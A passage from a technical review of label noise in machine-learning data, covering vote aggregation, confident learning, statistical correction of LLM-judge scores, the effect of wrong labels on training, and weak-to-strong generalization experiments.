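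Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that, in this model, the only feature of an item that affects a labeller's response is its true label. Misleading items violate that condition because they make every labeller more likely to err.

Suppose that Cal copies Ben. The two now always agree, so they always form the majority, and Ann disagrees with them on 64 of the 200 answers. The first round estimates Ben's and Cal's accuracy at 100% and that of Ann, the best labeller, at 68%. Later rounds don't change these estimates. Real panels of judge models can have a similar problem. When Kohli applied the algorithm to the MNLI verdicts, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%.

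Adding the correlations to the model requires more information than three graders' votes provide. Three graders who each accept or reject an item can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns sum to one, so only seven are independent, and the algorithm already uses them to estimate seven quantities: the share of correct items and two error rates for each grader. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem in veterinary testing, where adding terms for the dependence between tests leaves too little information for a unique estimate.

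Two labellers do not provide enough information, even if they are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models in this way and started the algorithm from 400 human labels.

The method can still be useful when its assumptions hold only roughly. *BayesPath* (2026) used a variant of it to recover the main mistakes of a model that reads tissue slides, such as taking heart for muscle, without using the true labels. The simulation study *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of test accuracy, but that these estimates were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as always right.

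### Errors that every labeller shares

No analysis of disagreement, however clever, can reveal an error that all labellers share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for numerical labels. Let f be the true value and e_j the error of labeller j, whose label is then g_j = f + e_j. The difference between two labels is

g_j − g_k = (f + e_j) − (f + e_k) = e_j − e_k

Subtracting one labeller's label from the other's cancels out the truth and any error they share. From the difference, we can work out how far each labeller's error is from their average error, but not how large that average is.

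Suppose three examiners give an essay 62, 64 and 69 marks. Their errors are −3, −1 and +4 if the essay deserves 65, but +7, +9 and +14 if it deserves 55. We cannot tell from the marks alone which case is true, and having the examiners mark a thousand more essays would not help if they were equally generous with all of them.

The shared error also affects which examiner to trust. If the essay deserves 65, the examiner who gave 64 is the most accurate, but if it deserves 55, the examiner who gave 62 is. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the truth differs but each of two supervisors makes the same predictions in both. To train the best student model, a developer should give the first supervisor five eighths of the weight in one situation and three eighths in the other.

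The full results assume squared error and a simple student model, and all the experiments use artificial data. The cancellation is arithmetic and doesn't depend on those conditions. A similar argument applies to accept-or-reject verdicts, because if every grader accepts an answer, the votes are the same whether or not it is correct. The Dawid-Skene algorithm can estimate error rates from votes alone only because it assumes that graders' errors are independent, which rules out shared errors.

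In Kohli's panel, 290 unanimous verdicts were right and 29 were wrong. Telling the two groups apart takes information from outside the votes, such as a trusted sample.

### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that when labellers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy and argue that combining the answers into one label loses what some labellers know from experience.

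Studies have found that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that people who live in a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depictions representative. If the people with the relevant experience are a minority of the labellers, a majority vote will repeatedly overrule them, and the resulting dataset will not show that they disagreed.

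A label can depend on who was asked. Munir and colleagues cite Jury Learning, a method that lets developers choose the mix of people whose judgments count. Changing that mix changed 14% of the verdicts on whether a text was toxic. Some agreement may also be insincere, because workers who fear losing their pay try to guess what the client wants. Munir and colleagues would record the range of views, ask labellers for their reasons and let them discuss difficult cases.

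Combining labels can produce an answer that most labellers did not give. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a Reddit comment from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 comments with emotion labels: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people labelled the comment and disagreed, choosing emotions that included joy, relief, admiration and gratitude. The dataset kept only labels that at least two people had chosen, which left "approval", although three of the five had not chosen it. A model trained on the dataset predicted these combined labels better than 87% of the human annotators did. Kucharski argues that such a model has at best learned the rule for combining the labels, which is not the same as understanding emotion.

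The argument does not carry over to questions with a correct answer. For example, reporting that 60% of graders accept the answer to a sum does not settle whether it is right. Kucharski contrasts the emotion labels with a livestock competition that Francis Galton reported in 1907, where guesses could be accurate because the ox had a true weight. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

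Some of the evidence that the review itself cites depends on there being correct answers. Wallace and colleagues found that people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowd workers. Abdelkadir and colleagues studied hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement between labellers can reach 71% and discussion among local experts can resolve it by bringing out the context. If discussion resolves the disagreement, much of it came from missing information.

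Developers can avoid some of this confusion by deciding in advance whether they want descriptive or prescriptive annotation, a distinction that *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) refers to. In a descriptive task, annotators give their own views, so differences between them are part of the result. In a prescriptive task, they are all meant to apply the same standard, so a difference means that somebody misapplied it or that the standard is unclear.

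Individual votes are worth keeping even on factual questions, as Munir and colleagues recommend. The Dawid-Skene algorithm requires them, and they help show which labels need checking. In Kohli's MNLI experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the others.

Keeping each labeller's vote does not reveal an error that they all make, because the votes agree. Recruiting people with different experience might reveal it, since the votes will differ if even one labeller avoids the mistake.

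## Finding wrong labels and estimating error rates

Many datasets keep only one label per item, so developers can't compare votes. They can still look for wrong labels by having a model predict each item's label and checking where the prediction differs from the existing one. The model makes mistakes too, so estimating how many labels are wrong also requires a sample with trusted labels.

### Confident learning

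Cleanlab, an open-source software package, looks for wrong labels with a method called confident learning. As Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang explain in *Confident Learning* (2019), it works like this:

1. Split the dataset into parts, often four. Train a model on all but one of them, use it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction. A model that had trained on an item might simply have memorized its label.
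2. For each label, take the items that carry it and average the probability that the model gives to that label. The average becomes the label's threshold.
3. Compare each item's probabilities with the thresholds. If a label reaches its threshold, count it as the item's likely true label. If several do, choose the most probable, and if none does, leave the item out.
4. Put the counts in a table of given labels against likely true labels, and scale each row up to the number of items with that given label.
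5. Flag the items whose likely true label differs from the given one. Some variants instead use the scaled table to decide how many items to flag, and then pick those whose given labels look least probable.

Suppose people have labelled 800 chatbot replies "helpful" and 200 "unhelpful", and the thresholds are 0.9 for "helpful" and 0.6 for "unhelpful". If the model gives "helpful" a probability of 0.8 for a reply labelled "unhelpful", the method does not flag the reply, because 0.8 is below the "helpful" threshold, which is high because this model generally gives "helpful" high probabilities. The method does flag a reply labelled "helpful" if the model gives "unhelpful" a probability of 0.65, which is above the "unhelpful" threshold.

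| Given label | Likely helpful | Likely unhelpful | Left out | Helpful, scaled | Unhelpful, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (800) | 570 | 30 | 200 | 760 | 40 |
| Unhelpful (200) | 24 | 96 | 80 | 40 | 160 |

The method flags 54 replies and estimates that 80 labels, or 8%, are wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the flags match the wrong labels exactly under conditions that require the model's probabilities to be close enough to the ideal ones and the chance of a wrong label to depend only on the item's true class. They also planted errors of this kind in a fifth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The method caught 86–88% of the errors, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. If it caught errors and flagged correct labels at the same rates in a dataset with only 3% wrong labels, about one flag in five would mark a real error.

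### Flags and real errors

A flag means only that the model's prediction differs from the label. Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to Amazon reviews, where the label is the customer's star rating. It found a real error in a five-star review whose writer had wanted to give three stars. It also flagged a correctly labeled one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because their simple model handled sarcasm badly.

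Other flags point to a problem with the categories. The method counted 645 ImageNet photographs labelled "projectile" as missiles, although a missile is a projectile. The researchers checked 500 flagged ImageNet photographs and found some kind of problem in 58%, including overlapping categories and pictures of several things. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones that people recognized.

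These limits matter for the figures on preference data that Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained by running Cleanlab on five public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
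| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they may include the model's own errors. A model that cannot predict which of two equally common labels applies will disagree with about half the labels, even if every label is right. SHP's figure is 47.77%, and if that many of its labels were wrong, they would be hardly more accurate than random ones.

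Prediction may be hard here because HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred, while Pan and colleagues focus on reward models that score one response at a time. A good response loses when the other one is better, and a model given only the losing response cannot detect this. The flagged share therefore does not establish how often people chose wrongly.

A low share can also be misleading. If the language model that labelled UltraFeedback consistently favoured long answers, another model could learn the same bias and predict the labels well, so confident learning would flag few of them. Splitting the data into parts would not help, because every part would have the same bias. The method is best at finding labels that break the dataset's usual pattern, so it can miss systematic errors.

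Pan and colleagues themselves argue that errors in preference data depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. That contradicts the assumption behind confident learning.

### Model ensembles and human review

Language models that have not trained on a dataset's labels are less likely to have learned its labeling patterns. Nahum and colleagues combined four such models, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave each one four differently worded prompts. They averaged the resulting probabilities to get one label per item and used the average as the ensemble's confidence. Experts then reviewed the items where the ensemble's label differed from the original.

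| Dataset | Items where the ensemble disagreed with the label | Share of these where experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 62% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 46% |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 43% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 28% |

Overall, the experts sided with the original label slightly more often than with the ensemble. But where the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The reply about Hillary Clinton's nomination was one of these, with a confidence of 98%. Developers can save effort by reviewing only the most confident disagreements, but they will miss some errors, since the experts also found wrong labels where the ensemble was less confident.

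Adding models and prompts to the ensemble improved its error detection and made the results more stable. But these measurements leave out errors that the ensemble shared with the original annotators.

To estimate the error rate for a whole dataset, reviewers also have to check some unflagged labels at random. For example, in a dataset of 10,000 labels with 1,000 flagged, reviewers might check 50 flagged labels and find 30 wrong, then check 150 unflagged labels and find 3 wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated error rate of 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. Checking only flagged labels would have missed the 1.8 percentage points that come from unflagged ones.

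When answers are sampled from groups, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the checks are divided among the groups. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by the model's stated confidence, then checked a sample from each group. With 200 checked answers, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points if larger groups got proportionally more checks, and by 4.6 points if every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so dividing the checks equally was worse than not grouping the answers.

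### Correcting a biased score

Developers often want to know what share of a model's answers are correct, and use a judge model because there are too many answers for people to check. The share that the judge passes equals its false positive rate plus J times the true share of correct answers. Rearranging this gives a correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false positive rate) / J

If a judge has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, its J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.7. When it passes 55% of the answers, the share that is actually correct is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 50%. The raw score can also be too low, because the same judge passes only 83% of the answers when 90% are correct.

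Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Developers estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with people's on a trusted sample. The estimates themselves are uncertain, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ + x² · b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

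Here p is the pass rate on n answers, x is the corrected rate, a is the false positive rate, and b is the false negative rate. The trusted sample contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones.

Suppose the judge above grades 10,000 answers, and the trusted sample has 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. The corrected estimate is 50%, give or take 7.1 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If we treated the error rates as exactly known, the margin would appear to be only 1.4 points. Having the judge grade a million answers would barely narrow the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that people checked.

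If people instead labeled 200 randomly chosen answers without the judge, the margin would be 6.9 points, so the judge has saved no human work. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge whose two error rates are equal needs a J above 0.71 to do better than human labels alone when half the answers are correct, and above 0.86 when 90% are correct.

Few judges reach that level on hard tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none reached it. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on another collection, AlpacaEval. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of checker and answerer. The correction formula required fewer human labels than direct checking for only six of those pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a test with images.

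A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a developer who relied on it would have needed four times as many human labels as one who checked answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been nearly as accurate. These comparisons favour the judges, because they leave out the cost of running them.

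### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the trusted sample only to measure the judge's error rates. If people checked a random sample of the answers, their labels also say something directly about the share that are correct. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the trusted sample)

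If the judge passes 55% of all answers and 54% of the trusted sample, while people pass 49% of the trusted sample, the estimated pass rate is 55% + (49% − 54%) = 50%. The method does not require the judge's errors to be random. A judge that passes too many confident answers also does so in the trusted sample, so the difference in brackets removes the average effect.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

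estimate = people's pass rate on the trusted sample + λ · (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the trusted sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value falls towards 0 as J does, so a useless judge does little harm to the estimate. The correction formula, by contrast, divides by J, so it becomes very unstable when J is small.

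The table compares the methods for the same judge as before, with 10,000 judged answers, 200 human labels and a true rate of 50%.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 55% | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Correction formula | 50% | ±7.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±5.4 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 50% | ±5.0 |

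With PPI++, the 200 human labels and the judge together give about as precise an estimate as 390 human labels alone. A judge can therefore be useful even if it saves no human labeling with the correction formula.

The correction formula is better when the trusted sample was not drawn from the answers being scored. Suppose a developer reuses an old sample in which 80% of the answers were correct and the judge passes 76%. In the new set, 50% of the answers are correct and the judge passes 55%. Prediction-powered inference adds the four-point gap from the old sample to the new score and estimates 59%. The correction formula still gives 50%, provided that the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues found a similar result in simulations.

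### Reusing error rates across models

A judge's error rates may differ between models, for example because one writes more persuasively than another, so rates measured once may not apply to every model. Suppose the judge above passes 30% of a more persuasive model's wrong answers instead of 20%. If that model is right half the time, its raw score is 60%, and a correction that still assumes 20% gives 57%. The same correction gives 50% for a less persuasive model with the same accuracy. Dividing by J widens the gap between the two models' scores from five points to seven.

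Fiedler found much larger distortions when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, according to each of two judges.

| Method | Biology: Mistral Large | Biology: Gemma 4 31B | Maths: Mistral Large | Maths: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
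| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was ahead of Qwen, but the raw scores put Qwen well ahead, and the shared correction widened that false lead. Both methods' confidence intervals excluded zero, so a developer could not have detected the mistake from them. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

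Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison. A large difference in J is a warning, but a small one does not guarantee that the comparison is sound. In maths, the judges' J values did not differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead when the two were practically tied.

### Choosing the annotating model

Conclusions can depend on which model does the labelling. With the shared correction, Qwen's false lead in biology was 33 points under one of Fiedler's judges and 22 under the other. Repeating an analysis with another judge can reveal such differences, but it would not have shown that Qwen's lead was false, because both judges made the same mistake. Lee and colleagues also found that a judge model's raw verdicts can rank models differently from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and that correcting the scores improved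 the ranking.

Before replacing human labellers with a model, a developer can leave out one labeller at a time and check whether the model agrees with the others at least as often as that person does. This test can mislead if the labellers are careless. Suppose three workers label text pairs at random, each calling 70% of them "consistent". They agree with each other on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), but a program that calls every pair consistent agrees with each of them on 70% and passes the test. If only 37% of the pairs really are consistent, a perfect labeller agrees with each worker on 45% and fails. Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers agreed with each other on 60.5% of pairs, not much more than the 58% in this example.

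Nahum and colleagues' ranking of nine models also changed when they used the experts' corrections instead of the original labels. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. Part of the change comes from the review's bias towards the language models' answers. But DeBERTa-v3's training labels also probably contained the same kinds of mistakes as the original test labels, so it could score well on the original labels by repeating those mistakes.

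## What wrong labels do in supervised training

In supervised training, a developer adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels in the training data. DeBERTa-v3 seems to have learned its annotators' mistakes, but a model can also become much more accurate than the labels it learned from. The outcome depends mainly on whether anything about an item predicts that its label is wrong.

### Random flips

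Suppose a task has two labels, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and random errors flip a share η of them. An item whose true label is y keeps that label with probability 1 − η and gets −y with probability η, so its average label is

(1 − η) · y + η · (−y) = (1 − 2η) · y

The flips multiply the average label by 1 − 2η, which shrinks it but keeps its sign as long as η is below one half. When 30% of labels are flipped, correct answers average +0.4 instead of +1, and wrong ones −0.4 instead of −1. A model that learns these averages and classifies by their sign still gets every item right. If η is one half, the average is zero, and above one half the model learns the opposite of the truth. The factor 1 − 2η is also Youden's J for a labeller whose two error rates both equal η.

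Random label flips increase the amount of data a model needs. Suppose that 55% of the answers that cite a source are correct, and the model has to learn that citing a source is weak evidence that an answer is correct. If correct answers are labeled +1 and incorrect ones −1, the labels average +0.10 (0.55 − 0.45) when they are clean and only +0.04 when 30% are flipped. The average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/√n, so it takes 400 clean labels to put the average two standard errors above zero, and 2,500 (6.25 times as many) when 30% are flipped. In general, the data needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped.

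| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The rule is an approximation that suits weak patterns. When one clean label would be enough to give the answer, it takes 15 labels, each with a 30% chance of being flipped, for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

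In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of how many wrong labels image classifiers can tolerate. They trained small networks on a mix of correctly labelled and randomly labelled pictures. With 100 randomly labelled pictures for each correctly labelled one on MNIST's handwritten digits, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. The best network still recognized 91% of the test digits.

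The network's data requirements fit the rule quite well. The correct label's lead over chance is 1 / (1 + α), which corresponds to 1 − 2η, so the total data needed should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean labels as 1 + α. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. That is a 5-fold increase, compared with the 4.6-fold increase (51/11) that the rule predicts.

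*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) later proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy despite random label errors, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The digits experiment, with about 89% wrong labels, was just below the ten-class limit.

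Rolnick and colleagues still found that clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones. The label errors in their experiment were also artificial and never depended on what a particular picture looked like.

### Systematic errors

When errors are systematic, the same calculation applies separately to each kind of item the model can distinguish. If a share η(x) of the labels is wrong for items of kind x, their average label is (1 − 2η(x)) · y, which has the wrong sign when η(x) exceeds one half. The best predictor of the labels is then wrong about those items, and training on more data increases the model's confidence in the wrong label.

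Suppose two datasets label statements by whether a passage supports them, and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. In the first, the errors are random, and the best predictor of the labels is right about every statement. In the second, the labellers marked every true but unsupported statement as supported, and these make up 10% of the total. The best predictor of these labels makes the same errors, so it is right only 90% of the time. If the developer tests each model on labels of the same kind as its training labels, the accurate model scores 90% and the biased one 100%.

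A bias has to affect most of the labels for one kind of example before it changes the model's predictions. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by skewing the random labels so that each digit had one wrong label that was more common than the others. Accuracy hardly changed until that wrong label was about as common as the correct one. If annotators wrongly accept 20% of the false answers written in a confident tone, a model trained on their labels will give such answers a higher probability of being correct but can still reject them.

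For some kinds of answers, human labels are wrong more often than right. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers accepted at least 91% of the factually wrong answers written in an authoritative style, so a model trained to match their labels would do best by accepting them too.

### Loss correction

Errors can also depend only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose labellers accept 60% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. Their labels carry some information, since J is 0.3, but they label most answers "correct" whether or not they are. A model trained on these labels in the ordinary way will learn to accept everything.

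A developer who knows the error rates can repair this. The rates form a noise matrix, another name for the labellers' confusion matrix:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Loss correction changes what the training procedure compares. If the model gives an answer a probability q of being correct, the procedure first converts q into the probability that a labeller would accept the answer:

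0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q

It then compares that figure with the label. Labellers accept 60% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, so the loss is lowest at q = 0 for wrong answers and at q = 1 for correct ones. The model can therefore learn to reject wrong answers even though most of them are labelled "correct".

In effect, training solves q = (share labelled correct − false positive rate) / J for each kind of answer. The same formula corrects a judge's overall pass rate. It does not restore the lost information. Labellers accept one kind of answer only 30 percentage points more often than the other, so the model needs more data to tell them apart.

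The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) distinguishes methods that estimate the structure of the label noise from those that don't, such as loss functions that are less sensitive to wrong labels. Loss correction needs such an estimate, and its results depend on how good the estimate is.

If the developer believes that the false positive rate is 20% when it is really 60%, the assumed J is 0.7 and a wrong answer gets q = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 57%, so the model still accepts it. Too high an estimate can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose labellers accept a kind of answer 81% of the time, and it is correct 70% of the time. If the developer assumes a false positive rate of 75%, J is 0.15 and q is (0.81 − 0.75) / 0.15 = 40%, so the model rejects answers that are probably correct. For clear-cut answers, any estimate between 30% and 90% leads to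 the right verdict, though the probabilities may be off.

Using one matrix when the error rate depends on the item does more harm. Suppose that labellers accept 90% of wrong answers written in a confident tone and 30% of those written in a cautious tone, and that the two are equally common. The average is 60%, which matches the matrix. But for confident wrong answers, the correction gives q = (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 1. It makes the model completely sure that these answers are correct, whereas ordinary training would have left it 90% sure.

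Confident learning produces a table that a developer can use to estimate the noise matrix, but it assumes that errors depend only on an item's true class. Measuring the labellers' error rates separately for each style, on a trusted sample, would show where errors also depend on style.

### Memorization and early stopping

The calculations so far assume that a model learns the average label for each kind of item. A large network can also memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, networks tend to do this, which makes them less accurate on new data.

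*Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that learned addition from data with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). By training step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabeled sums, although the training data contained only wrong answers to them. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only later. By the end of training, they had memorized almost all the wrong answers and still solved almost every new sum, so they must have stored the wrong labels as exceptions while keeping the general rule for addition.

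Early stopping makes use of this order. The developer regularly measures accuracy on items outside the training data and ends training when it stops improving. In this experiment, a model stopped at the right moment would have learned to add but not yet learned the false sums.

Models can also memorize wrong labels before they learn the general pattern. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models soon matched 100% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, but improved on new problems only much later. They memorized wrong labels faster than clean ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. Stopping training early would have produced a model that had memorized its training data without learning arithmetic. Both studies planted errors in simple tasks, so they are weak evidence of when a large language model would start to memorize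 wrong labels in ordinary fine-tuning data.

The labels used to decide when to stop training may also be wrong. Random flips do little harm because they narrow the gap between the scores of a better and a worse model without reversing it. If the labels share a bias with the training data, the score can keep rising while the model learns the bias.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Labels from a small model contain many systematic errors, because the model fails on particular kinds of items. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained larger models on such labels to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model stood in for the people. The experiment had three steps:

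1. Train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

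If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student is 75% accurate, and the large model trained on correct labels is 80% accurate, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the large model, or 75% of the gap. A student that is only as accurate as its supervisor has recovered 0%.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. On preference data for reward models, they usually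 recovered only about 10%.

A student model can outperform its weaker supervisor because it already knows a good deal from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to perform. But it also copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. If the two models agreed only when both were right, their rate of agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement than that, so the models must have shared mistakes.

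The students began copying their supervisors' errors during their first pass through the training data. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before that pass ended. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the errors rather than memorizing particular labels. Stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have raised the recovered share on language tasks by 15 percentage points. A developer without correct labels cannot find that peak, and using the weak labels to choose when to stop left the recovered share 10 points lower than using the correct ones.

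Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The added term slightly hurt smaller students. The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the label, which is more likely with a larger student.

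A chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, worked better for chess. The chain helped only a little on language tasks in early trials, and not at all on the preference data.

Human supervision may work less well than the experiment suggests. Burns and colleagues point out that the students were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which already included good answers to tasks like these. This pretraining may also make human mistakes easier for models to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but that might not hold if the supervisors were people.

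*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the error of a student model trained on a weaker model's labels. The bounds depend on how accurate the weak model is on new data and how well calibrated it is. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. The paper also concludes that the student should not train on the weak labels for too long.

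### Errors the student can represent

Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce models of different quality. Suppose two equally accurate examiners mark handwritten essays, and a separate model learns to predict each examiner's marks from typed copies. One examiner takes marks off for untidy handwriting, and the other for short essays. If handwriting is unrelated to anything in the typed text, the first model cannot reproduce its examiner's bias, which averages out like random noise. The typed copies do show how long each essay is, so the second model learns its examiner's bias in full.

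Li and Cai express this mathematically for students that fit labels by least squares. Such a student can represent only certain patterns, for instance those that depend on the typed text. The supervisor's error splits into a part that follows these patterns and a part that is uncorrelated with all of them. With unlimited data, the student inherits the first part and filters out the second:

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

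All errors here are mean squared errors. A student trained on correct labels may still have some error because the truth involves patterns it cannot represent. In Li and Cai's example, that error is 2, and the supervisors' average error is 5 in both cases.

| | Student can represent little of the error | Student can represent most of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part the student can represent | 1 | 4 |
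| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with the supervisors' labels | 3 | 6 |

The student does better than its supervisors in the first case and worse in the second. Measuring the supervisors' accuracy would not distinguish the two cases.

A developer who weights supervisors by accuracy can give almost no weight to one that deserves most of it, because a supervisor's errors can be large but harmless to the student. In a simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when they had no particular direction.

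Unlabelled data cannot determine how much weight to give each supervisor, because it does not reveal errors that all the supervisors share. Correct labels can determine this, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on how complex the student is. A developer choosing among five supervisors has at most four quantities to estimate.

The result fits Burns and colleagues' finding that students gain more when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, but it does not explain why larger students copied fewer mistakes even though they should be able to represent more of them. A likely reason is that fine-tuning uses limited data, and pretraining makes the right pattern much easier to learn than another model's mistakes. Li and Cai assume a linear student and do not establish how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

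### Selecting weak labels

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct. Its input is the weak model's internal state as the model finishes its answer, which may contain signs of an error that the answer does not show. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores the weak model's labels on a new dataset. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

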